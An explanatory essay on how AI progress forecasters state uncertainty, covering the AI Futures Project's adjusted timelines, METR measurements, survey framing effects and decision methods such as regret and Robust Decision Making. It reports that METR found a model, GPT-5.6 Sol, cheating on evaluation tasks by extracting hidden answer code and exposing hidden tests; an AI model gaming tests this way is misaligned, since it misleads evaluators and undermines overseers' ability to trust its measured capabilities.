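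## How do AI forecasters state the limits of their numbers?

Nobody can yet score the most important forecasts of AI progress, so readers depend on forecasters to tell them how much to trust the numbers. Some forecasters adjust a model's output by hand and explain why. Others publish several answers, attach conditions to a date, or describe what could happen without saying how likely it is. Some of these caveats are much easier to check than others.

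### Adjusting the model's answer

When the AI Futures Project released its new model in December 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo each published two forecasts. One was the model's output with their own parameters, and the other was an "all-things-considered" forecast that adjusted for what the model leaves out.

| Quantity | Model's output | All-things-considered forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, Lifland's median | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
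| Automated coder, Lifland's 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 |
| Automated coder, Kokotajlo's median | 2029 | 2030 |
| Chance that superintelligence follows within one year (Lifland) | 26% | 30% |
| Chance that it follows within three years (Lifland) | 43% | 60% |

Lifland gave two main reasons for the later dates. Training data might become a bottleneck, whereas the model assumes that data improve in step with algorithms. He also expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes. He had made the same allowance in April 2025, when he forecast the superhuman coder for 2030 although the old model's output was December 2028. He now thought 2030 looked like the better forecast. This time he allowed less for undiscovered mistakes because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly.

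Kokotajlo added his year partly out of the same caution. He also allowed for earlier and later outcomes, giving about a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

Because both forecasts are public, a reader can accept the model and reject the adjustment, or the reverse. The April 2025 forecast also had an all-things-considered version, but the only explanation for the adjustment was that it covered geopolitics and the wider economy, so critics had no details to examine.

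Lifland's adjustments also show why pushing every date back a little isn't enough. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, he moves the model's date for the automated coder about a year and a half later, but moves its date for AI that beats top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks about a year and a half earlier. The model leaves out AI's help with designing chips and automating the rest of the economy, which he expects to speed up the later stage.

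Personal adjustments are hard for others to check. Kokotajlo mentioned private information and wrote that he expected to move towards somewhat shorter timelines when he revisited the question in one to three months. A forecaster who expects to raise a probability next month should raise it now, so by his own reasoning the chance he published for an early date was probably too low. His median did move earlier by April, though partly because of METR's new data.

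### Letting readers change the inputs

The model's website lets visitors replace the forecasters' guesses with their own. Someone who doubts that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last can set that parameter to 1 and see how the forecast date changes. Two people who disagree about the date can use the site to find out which parameter is causing the disagreement.

Visitors to a forecast's website can change only what the modellers made adjustable. Some critics of *AI 2027* complained that the assumptions constraining its results most should have come first, not in the appendices. They saw no point in arguing over parameter ranges if the model's structure already settles the conclusion. Lifland replied that his forecast of what follows the superhuman coder did not assume an explosive acceleration driven by software. A substantial share of the simulations had none, and a reader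 could enter values that made one less likely than not. A later version of the website partly addresses the complaint by letting visitors vary some of the structure. It offers three ways to set the requirement for an automated coder, one of them based on uplift instead of time horizons.

The website also has to open with default parameters, and people may mistake the default results for the forecast. It first showed results with Lifland's parameters and said so, but the AI Futures Project complains that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror all presented them as Kokotajlo's view. The group has since made Kokotajlo's parameters the default.

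### Several answers instead of one

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR published three estimates.

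| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the choice of scoring rule can shift the estimate by about a year and a half of progress. The interval for the usual rule, 5 to 40 hours, includes neither of the other estimates because it assumes that rule. A reader who saw only the first row would badly underestimate the uncertainty.

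METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI, that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. That conclusion seems reasonable, but it relies on evidence other than the measurement. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

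Reporters can handle three numbers, though they are harder to quote than one. For example, eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gave the lowest and highest figures and explained the difference.

Forecasters can say whether a number is more likely to be too high or too low. METR (2026) updated its experiment on whether AI tools make programmers faster. Programmers who had taken part in the 2025 trial finished tasks in about 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. But METR warned that the speedup could be much higher among the programmers and tasks missing from the experiment. That would happen if the people who gain most from AI are the least willing to work without it. Widening the interval in both directions would have been less informative, because it wouldn't have shown which way the estimate was likely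 to be wrong.

### When the evidence is secret

METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's benchmark index gave 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, while METR's overall range was wider, from 1.3 to 3. METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

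Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal, but this acknowledgement doesn't help anyone outside Anthropic check whether 1.3 to 3 is the right range.

### Conditional dates and unweighted possibilities

The Forecasting Research Institute asks separately whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive and, if so, when. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. To count as AGI, an AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

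Readers who ignore the condition get the wrong probability. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the unconditional median is later. The 40% is approximate because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly. The panel's median also doesn't show how much its members disagree. A panel split evenly between 2040 and 2060 could report the same median as one whose members all said 2050.

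The International AI Safety Report 2026, written for governments by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is more cautious. It says that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down or level off, continue at its present pace, or accelerate dramatically, but not how likely each is. This fairly describes the disagreement among experts, and governments with different views can all accept it. But almost any outcome would be consistent with it, so the outcome won't show whose view was better.

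### How a title year became a prediction

The front page of *AI 2027* said that predicting superhuman AI was impossible. As the AI Futures Project later pointed out, it also compared the work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which are useful even though nobody can foresee the war. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast interview, Lifland says the group wrote two endings partly out of worry that a single one would make it look more confident than it was.

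But the title *AI 2027* contains a year, which Lifland explains in the interview was roughly Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He says Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published, though the team still thought 2027 was close to the single most likely year. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

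The most likely year (the mode) can be well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 45% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative chance passes 50%.

Early in 2026, several newspapers compared the group's old mode with its new median, which made its forecast seem to have changed more than it had. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, a Romanian article based on one in the Guardian, gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. The group accepted some of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently.

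It also publishes a third kind of date, the one the model gives when every parameter is set to its median. This can differ from the median of the simulations. Suppose a milestone needs both better chips and better algorithms, and each independently has an even chance of being ready by 2030. With both inputs at their medians, the model gives 2030, but the chance that both will be ready by then is only one in four.

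### The graph that the model did not make

*AI 2027* also had a graph of METR's time horizons, with a curve that rose steeply towards a superhuman coder in early 2027. The group drew this curve using a simpler method than its timelines model, though readers could easily assume the model had produced it. Each doubling in the curve took 15% less time than the last, compared with 10% in the model. The group chose 15% so that the curve would reach a superhuman coder at about the right date for the story. Lifland later explained that the higher figure was a crude substitute for AI's help with research, which the curve otherwise left out.

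The first version of the graph also gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15, and left out the two earliest systems in METR's data. Later versions fixed these mistakes and spread through blogs and social media. Members of the group plotted new AI systems against the curve there and described the match as weak evidence for their forecast. The match wasn't evidence for the model, because the model hadn't generated the curve. After titotal questioned the graph, Lifland plotted simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, agreed that the graph was not representative of those runs, and apologised.

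An accurate graph can also hide its limits. METR's chart shows Claude Opus 4.6 as a single dot, and readers have to hover over it to see how wide the interval around it is (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). A screenshot of the chart may not include the interval. David Rein of METR insisted online, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

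Even a clearly worded caveat may be lost when others repeat a finding. METR's November study found no major obstacle to further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but METR said it had no confidence in this finding because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work. The opening of thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* restated the finding as "There are no clear bottlenecks in the way", though the post soon acknowledged that progress might hit some.

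### Surveys depend on the question

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median forecast was 2047. For every occupation, the median was 2116, 69 years later, even though occupations are made up of tasks and a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation too. Researchers also gave later dates when asked how likely a milestone was by a given year than when asked for the year in which it would reach a given probability.

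The choice of survey question changes the answer by decades, so a quoted "2047" is incomplete without the question. The gap between the answers is also evidence that many respondents had no settled view.

Surveys inside AI companies have similar problems. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) judged that a survey of how staff used the company's model was little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. In informal Slack polls that October, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because the answers took little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much.

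### How readers react to stated uncertainty

In 2025 Lifland considered adding a prominent warning that his timelines forecast relied on intuitive guesses. He hesitated because he thought ordinary readers might then dismiss a forecast he considered informative, though he admitted this might be motivated reasoning.

Experiments suggest that readers tolerate uncertainty better than he feared. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, reports five experiments with 5,780 participants, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a sentence warning that the true number could be higher or lower. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only a little, and mostly when the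 warning was in words.

These were official statistics with fairly narrow ranges, whereas Lifland's final forecast for the automated coder had a 10th percentile in mid-2027 and a 90th in 2085. Readers who see such a wide range may well trust the forecast less, perhaps rightly.

Another experiment more closely resembles the situation of a forecaster who keeps revising. In *When evidence changes* (2024), Charlotte Dries and colleagues had people read an announcement about a vaccine and later told them that the evidence had changed. People who had read about uncertainty in the original announcement lost less trust. A forecaster who leaves out a warning to seem more credible may therefore lose more trust at the next revision.

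The wording of uncertainty also affects how readers understand it. The IPCC assigns a range of probabilities to words such as "likely". For a 2009 paper, David Budescu and colleagues asked 223 people what probabilities sentences from an IPCC report conveyed. The answers tended to be too close to 50%, even when people could look up the panel's definitions. A 2014 study with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries found the same tendency. It also found that people came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence itself included the numerical range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", than when the definition appeared elsewhere in the document.

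### Precise dates and vague words

One complaint about AI forecasts is that a median such as "December 2030" suggests knowledge that nobody has. A critic of *AI 2027* worried that some readers would see pages of fancy numbers and feel unable to argue with them. The opposite complaint is about vague forecasts, which nobody can score or correct.

In 1951 an American intelligence estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia as "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the work, had meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked his colleagues what they had meant by the phrase, which they had all approved, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Lifland and Kokotajlo used the same phrase about superhuman coders by 2027, but they also gave a figure of about 25–40%, so readers could tell what they meant.

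AI companies have been less clear. Anthropic wrote that "we expect" extremely capable AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to ask what probability this meant. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the AI doesn't arrive by then, a forecast of 55% scores about 0.30 and a forecast of 90% scores 0.81. Because "we expect" could mean either probability, Anthropic could claim the better score afterwards.

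A numerical forecast can still be vague. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%". That rules out 10% but could mean either 35% or 48%.

The complaint about vague words seems stronger when forecasters can give a range with each number, because a precise median is misleading mainly when people quote it alone. Numbers also let readers see how much a forecaster's view has changed. The AI Futures Project lists Kokotajlo's medians for AGI from 2018 onward, some of them reconstructed from answers to related questions. They went from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by the end of that year, 2027 in late 2022 and December 2030 in January 2026. Readers could not see these changes if he had only written that AGI "could come fairly soon". The changes are also a reason not to take the month in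 "December 2030" very seriously.

There is also some direct evidence that precision helps. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues analysed 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament and found that rounding them into a few broad categories, as words do, made them less accurate. But those questions resolved soon enough for forecasters to learn from their mistakes, and nobody has shown that the difference between 30% and 35% means anything for an event decades away.

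### What a usable statement contains

Leaving out a forecast's conditions can change the claim, as when a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 becomes 50%. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project said its forecasts were conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown by governments or companies would not count against them. Forecasters also have to define the milestone and say whether the date is a mode or a median.

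Readers also need to know where each important input came from. The graph in *AI 2027* misled people because a number chosen to fit a story looked like the output of a model. Forecasters can avoid this by marking each input as a measurement, an estimate from data or a guess. They should also say when outsiders can't see the evidence, as with METR's study of Anthropic.

It is useful to name the assumption that changes the answer most and give the answer under a reasonable alternative, as METR did with its scoring rules. A long list of caveats is less useful because it doesn't tell readers which one matters. Forecasters who know which way an omission biases the result should also say so. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasts based on time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, because work inside OpenAI and Google is far messier than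 benchmark tasks. Someone who extrapolates a time horizon should say that the result may be too optimistic about real research, not just that benchmarks are imperfect.

Finally, forecasters should say what evidence would change their forecast, preferably evidence that will arrive long before the event. In December 2025, Kokotajlo gave a good example that anyone could check within about a year. He wrote that AI revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 would be evidence for shorter timelines, and that growth of twofold or less would be evidence for longer ones.

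His December forecast contained nearly everything a reader needs, but it was spread over a long post and a website. A short version might read as follows. There is an even chance of an automated coder by 2030, if computing power and research staff grow roughly as projected. The current time horizons are METR's measurements, but the horizon an automated coder needs is a guess. The model itself gives a date of 2029, or 2034 if doublings of the time horizon don't get easier. It omits any shortage of training data, which would probably make the date later. Revenue growth in 2026 will be an early sign of whether the forecast is too slow or too fast.

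## How can a decision rest on a model nobody fully trusts?

A flawed model is good enough for a decision if no plausible correction to it would change the choice. Someone packing for a trip doesn't need to know whether the chance of rain is 60% or 80%, because an umbrella is worth carrying either way. An error of 20 percentage points would matter to the traveller only if it changed whether the umbrella was worth carrying.

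Decision analysts call that point a threshold. To find it, they have to work out what each plan would cost in each future, a step that people arguing about forecasts often skip.

### One technology, two arrival dates

Suppose a government expects a disruptive technology but doesn't know whether it will arrive early (within about three years) or much later. The government can act early at full scale, wait, or act in stages, paying for some preparations now and completing them only if it sees signs of an early arrival. The table gives invented costs in billions of dollars, including any damage the technology does. Acting early costs more if the technology is late, because the measures burden the economy for years before they are useful.

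| Plan | Cost if early | Cost if late | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act early | 10 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Act in stages | 35 | 12 | 25 | 12 | 25 |

A plan's regret in a given future is the difference between its outcome and that of the best plan for that future. If the government waits and the technology arrives early, it pays 100 when it could have paid 10, so its regret is 90. The staged plan isn't the best plan in either future, but its largest regret is the smallest of the three. The statistician Leonard Savage described this way of choosing in 1951, and it requires no probabilities.

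With a probability p of early arrival, the government can also compare average costs:

act early: 30 − 20p

wait: 100p

act in stages: 12 + 23p.

The staged plan is cheapest when p is between 12/77 and 18/43, or about 16% and 42%.

| Chance of early arrival | Act early | Wait | Act in stages | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.0 | 10.0 | 14.3 | Wait |
| 20% | 26.0 | 20.0 | 16.6 | Act in stages |
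| 30% | 24.0 | 30.0 | 18.9 | Act in stages |
| 40% | 22.0 | 40.0 | 21.2 | Act in stages |
| 50% | 20.0 | 50.0 | 23.5 | Act early |

Two forecasters who estimate the probability at 20% and 40% could disagree about whose model is better, but both should support the staged plan. If their estimates were 10% and 50%, the difference would affect which plan each should support.

Corrections to the AI 2027 model cut its estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. If "early" meant by that date and a government faced these costs, it would have acted early under the original estimate and in stages under the corrected one. At a 30% chance, acting in stages instead of early saves 5.1 billion on average. A further correction from 30% to 25% would have saved nothing, because the government would still have acted in stages.

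The costs are usually guesses too, so an analyst should vary them. If the staged plan would cost 45 instead of 35 in the early future, it is cheapest only between about 18% and 34%. Its largest regret rises to 35, and acting early becomes the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

### Robust Decision Making

Two futures and three plans fit in a small table, but a real decision can involve thousands of futures. Lempert, Popper and Bankes, who defined deep uncertainty, set out a method for such cases, called Robust Decision Making, in their 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Analysts start with the plans and search for futures in which each one fails, whereas conventional analysts first ask which future is most likely and then look for the best plan for it.

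1. The analysts sit down with the people who have to decide. Together they list the uncertain factors, the available actions, the measures of success and the models that connect them.
2. They run each plan through the models under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They treat each run as a projection, so nobody has to say how likely it is.
3. They search the runs in which a plan did badly for a few conditions that those runs have in common.
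4. They change the plan to cope with those conditions, or add new plans, and run everything again.
5. They compare the plans that remain and ask how likely the bad conditions would have to be before a different plan became the better choice.

In the example, the last step gives the figures of 16% and 42%. People consider probabilities only at the end, when they know which ones matter.

The method makes good use of simple models. In their 2003 book, Lempert, Popper and Bankes tried it on a century of economic growth and pollution, using a small model of the world called Wonderland. They used the model only to find out which strategies failed and why, since it is far too simple to predict the year 2100.

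#### The Colorado River

In 2012 the US Bureau of Reclamation and the seven states that share the Colorado River completed a study of whether the river could meet demand until 2060. RAND analysts led by David Groves used Robust Decision Making for part of it. The participants had several defensible ways to estimate the river's future flow but no agreed way to choose between them. One relied on measurements from the past century, others on tree rings that record much older droughts, and another on climate models.

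The analysts used all of them. They combined 1,959 sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of rules for operating the reservoirs, which made 23,508 possible futures. For each one, they simulated whether the water in Lake Mead, the largest reservoir, would fall below 1,000 feet above sea level.

They found that the lake was vulnerable when both the river's long-run average flow fell below about 15 million acre-feet a year and its average over eight dry years fell below about 13 million. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) Officials can monitor both quantities without deciding which climate model is right.

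The analysts then tested packages of measures such as conservation, water reuse and desalination. In the simulation, managers added a measure only after river flows and reservoir levels passed warning points. The packages made failures less common but didn't prevent them in the driest futures. Conservation by cities and farms was useful in many of the difficult futures, so officials could start there without committing to the most expensive projects.

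### Triggers agreed in advance

The staged plan in the example also depends on the government noticing signs of early arrival in time. The government spends 12 on preparations and another 23 to complete them if it sees those signs, for a total of 35 in the early future.

Suppose that missing the signs raises the cost of early arrival to 90. A 10% chance of missing them then raises the staged plan's average cost under early arrival from 35 to 40.5 and its regret from 25 to 30.5, so acting early has the smaller regret. But if early arrival has a 30% chance, the staged plan still has the lowest overall average cost until the chance of missing the signs reaches about 31%.

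Planners therefore try to agree beforehand on what they will measure, which value will trigger action and what the action will be. England's Environment Agency took this approach in its 2012 plan for protecting London from tidal flooding. The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, and can bring work forward or delay it as they change. After its ten-year review, it changed the date for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050.

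Where to set a trigger depends on how long the response takes. Suppose a technology becomes dangerous when some measured ability reaches a level D, the ability doubles every T months and the government needs L months to respond. It has to act when the ability reaches

D / 2^(L/T).

A government that needs a year to respond should act when the ability reaches a quarter of the dangerous level if it doubles every six months, and an eighth if it doubles every four. If the government sets the trigger at a quarter and the doubling time turns out to be four months, it has only eight months to do a year's work. Since METR's time horizons can be off by a factor of two, a cautious government relying on them would halve the trigger, though it would then act too soon more often.

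In 2024 Karnofsky proposed a similar approach for AI developers, which he called if-then commitments. For example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, then its developer must make sure that users can't easily get that help. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on the rule, but those who agreed to it may refuse to follow it when the time comes. Kokotajlo's suggested test, whether AI revenue grows twofold or fourfold in 2026, gives people a way to update their forecasts, but nobody has committed to act differently based on the result.

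### How the list of futures can decide the result

Choosing by regret has a serious weakness, because the result depends on which futures the analyst includes. The analyst might add a future in which the technology arrives too suddenly for the government to carry out the second stage. In that future, acting early costs 60, staging 110 and waiting 150. The staged plan's largest regret is now 50, while the largest regret from acting early is still 30, so acting early becomes the better choice by this method.

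It wins no matter how unlikely the sudden arrival is. If that future has a 1% chance and ordinary early arrival has a 30% chance, staging still costs least on average, at about 19.9 compared with 24.3 for acting early. An analyst who wants a particular answer can get it by adding a far-fetched future or leaving out an inconvenient one.

Another problem with choosing by regret, which the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954, is that adding a plan nobody would choose can change which of the other plans is preferred. In the example with the two original futures, the government might also consider a crash programme that costs 2 if the technology is early and 80 if it is late. Its largest regret is 80, so nobody choosing by regret would adopt it. But it lowers the best possible cost in the early future from 10 to 2, which raises the staged plan's largest regret to 33. Acting early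 still has a largest regret of 30, so the government now prefers it to the staged plan.

"Robust" can also mean different things. A government that minimized its worst cost instead of its worst regret would act early, because acting early would never cost more than 30.

These problems are worst when people follow the rule automatically. In Robust Decision Making, analysts mostly use regret to find where a plan is weak, and decision-makers then judge how much that weakness worries them. This gives extreme cases less weight, but they can still discuss only the futures included in the model.

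### Should the government assign a probability anyway?

Many decision theorists would say that the government needs a probability, however rough. On this Bayesian view, a probability is a degree of belief, and a rational person chooses the plan with the best expected value. Savage gave the classic argument in 1954, when he proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they had one probability for each event and a single scale of value.

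On this view, the government can't avoid the question by using regret. If it chooses the staged plan, it acts as if early arrival has a 16–42% chance, and it should check whether it believes that. If everyone involved thinks the chance is 2%, the staged plan costs about 12.5 on average and waiting costs 2. The staged plan may still be a reasonable form of protection, but they should know that it costs about 10.5 more on average.

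Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, attacked the idea of a single probability in 1961. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that black is less likely than red, and the second implies that it is more likely, so no single probability of black fits both. Savage's followers regard these choices as a mistake. Others think they are a sensible reaction to knowing the odds in one case and not in the other.

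People in the second group often use imprecise probabilities, which are ranges instead of single numbers. If the government's range for early arrival is 20–40%, the staged plan is best at every value in it. If the range is 10–50%, each of the three plans is best at some values, so the government needs another rule. It could find each plan's highest average cost across the range and pick the plan for which that figure is lowest. That is again the staged plan, whose highest average cost is 23.5, compared with 28 for acting early and 50 for waiting.

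Using a range of probabilities instead of a single one can lead someone to miss a certain gain. In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga described two bets on the same event. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Together they guarantee a profit of $5, but someone with a wide range for the event could turn down the first bet and then the second. Defenders of ranges reply that she should consider the two bets together, but people can't always predict what choice they'll face next.

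This dispute need not affect a decision like the government's. A Bayesian with a single figure of 30% and someone with a range of 20–40% choose the same plan. A practical approach is to start with a rough range, compare it with the thresholds, and argue about a more exact figure only if a threshold falls inside the range.

### Acting on AI 2027

titotal ended the critique of the AI 2027 timelines model with an objection to how people used it. titotal didn't mind "shoddy toy models" as an intellectual exercise, but did mind people basing life decisions on them. A physicist, titotal wrote, wants a model to have a strong conceptual justification or a record of matching data before acting on it, and this one had neither. titotal advised people to look for plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI, and to avoid actions that could blow up in their face if they turned out to be badly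 wrong.

In the worked example, this is good advice because the staged plan does tolerably well in both futures, and the government can see that without a timelines model. But the advice is incomplete. A commenter replied that people can hardly choose a robust plan without at least a vague idea of how likely the possibilities are. Comparing plans by regret avoids that need only by letting any listed future rule out a plan, however unlikely that future is, and titotal didn't say which futures to list.

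#### Inaction as a bet

Michelle Ma, who works on AI governance, admired titotal's technical criticism but disagreed with the advice. She argued that doing nothing is also a bet, because a person who ignores a bad model still acts on some other model, usually an unstated one such as "staying in my current job is normally right". The examples she found of people changing their lives because of short AI timelines were career changes, higher savings, and delays to doctorates, house purchases and having children. She thought these were reasonable hedges because none would do irreversible damage if AI progress turned out to be slow.

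Like the staged plan, most of her examples give up a little in the slow future and provide some protection in the fast one. Delaying children may not fit this pattern, because some people who wait a few years will no longer be able to have them.

Ma's second argument is more troubling for titotal. She wrote that a good middle plan may not exist in policy. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might work with the present administration or go into state-level policy at once, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise. A person who tries to do half of each may do badly in both futures.

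The example can represent this by making the staged plan worse. If it costs 70 in the early future and 20 in the late one, it is not the cheapest plan at any probability. The government then has to choose between acting early and waiting, and the threshold is 25%. A crude model that can't distinguish 20% from 30% can't settle that choice.

A wrong choice near the threshold costs little on average. If the chance is really 30% and the government waits, it pays 30 on average instead of 24. At 50%, the same mistake costs 30. A government that waits and is unlucky still pays 100. But a crude model that puts the chance at 60% and might be wrong by 20 points is good enough to rule out waiting.

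#### The least bad model

Lifland defended publishing the model as the "least bad" one available. Readers could see where the numbers came from, and others could criticise the model or build on it. He challenged critics to produce a better one.

A model can be the best available and still not be worth acting on. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that average growth turned slightly negative in countries whose public debt exceeded 90% of national income. Politicians in Europe and America cited the result to support spending cuts. In 2013 three other economists found that a spreadsheet error had left five countries out of an average. After correcting this and some other choices, they put average growth in the high-debt countries at 2.2% a year. Politicians would have avoided a false argument for cuts if they had never seen the original figure.

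A model should be judged against what people would do without it. A government that would have chosen the staged plan on common sense might instead act early because a model gives a 55% chance. If the real chance is 30%, that switch loses 5.1 on average, even if every rival model is worse.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sided with Lifland in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He thought titotal was holding forecasts of human affairs to the standards of physics, which no such forecast can meet. People can't wait for a better model before deciding, so the alternative to a rough model is usually a made-up number or none at all. Mowshowitz accepted that a model has to reach some minimum quality to be useful, however poor the alternatives are, and thought this one did.

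He also argued that modellers have to justify an assumption only if it affects the outcome. This is the same test as the one for decisions, applied one step earlier, and it is a good reason to ignore many small faults. But modellers still have to justify the assumptions that titotal criticised most strongly, because some of them change the predicted date by years.

Gregory Lewis, another commenter, suggested that someone who has to use toy models should use a wide range of them, including some in which progress slows or stops, and give the AI 2027 model very little weight. This seems better than either relying on the model or discarding it. In the example, if one model gives a 55% chance of early arrival and the others give 15%, a person who puts a quarter of the weight on the first model gets 25% and chooses the staged plan. Putting half the weight on it gives 35% and the same choice.

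### Probabilities of extinction

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

Forecasts of extinction by AI rest on personal judgement, because forecasters have neither similar cases to count, as car insurers do, nor a theory from which to calculate the risk, as astronomers do for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave practically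 zero.

Forecasters usually answer such doubts by pointing to their records. Narayanan and Kapoor showed with a thought experiment that this answer can't work for rare events. In it, two forecasters know the exact probability of every event, but one never states a figure below 1% and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. It would take around a hundred million graded forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the difference in their scores under a common scoring rule, or around a trillion under the squared-error rule.

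Their last argument was that the state in a liberal democracy cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They did not object to companies or individuals using the forecasts privately, or to governments using forecasts of nearer milestones for lower-stakes decisions.

#### Which policies the disagreement affects

The gap between 0.38% and 3% is nearly eightfold, but whether it matters depends on the policy. If extinction has probability p and would cost H, a measure that costs C and removes a fraction e of the risk is worth having when

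p > C / (eH).

| Cost of the measure, as a share of the harm | Share of the risk removed | Threshold | Median superforecaster (0.38%) | Median expert (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0.1% | Worth it | Worth it |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1% | Not worth it | Worth it |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 10% | Not worth it | Not worth it |

If the true probability lies between the two medians, unreliable estimates can therefore support the cheapest measure and count against the most expensive, but they can't show whether the one in between is worthwhile. If the true probability could be a thousand times lower than either median, as Narayanan and Kapoor think possible, the estimates can't show whether the cheapest measure is worthwhile either.

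The formula also stops being useful if people put an almost unlimited value on H, for example by counting every life that might ever exist. The threshold then falls to nearly zero, so even a tiny probability justifies almost any measure. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely his existence is. They are right to distrust this reasoning, because the answer depends entirely on the value placed on H and not on any evidence about AI.

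A reader's comment on the essay raises a difficulty with e. Someone might put the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact near zero because people would deflect the asteroid. People would still need to build telescopes, because the low estimate depends on having them. For AI it is even harder to say what would happen without precautions, because making a system do what its users want is part of making a product that sells. A single probability of extinction doesn't show how much a given policy would change it.

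#### Replies

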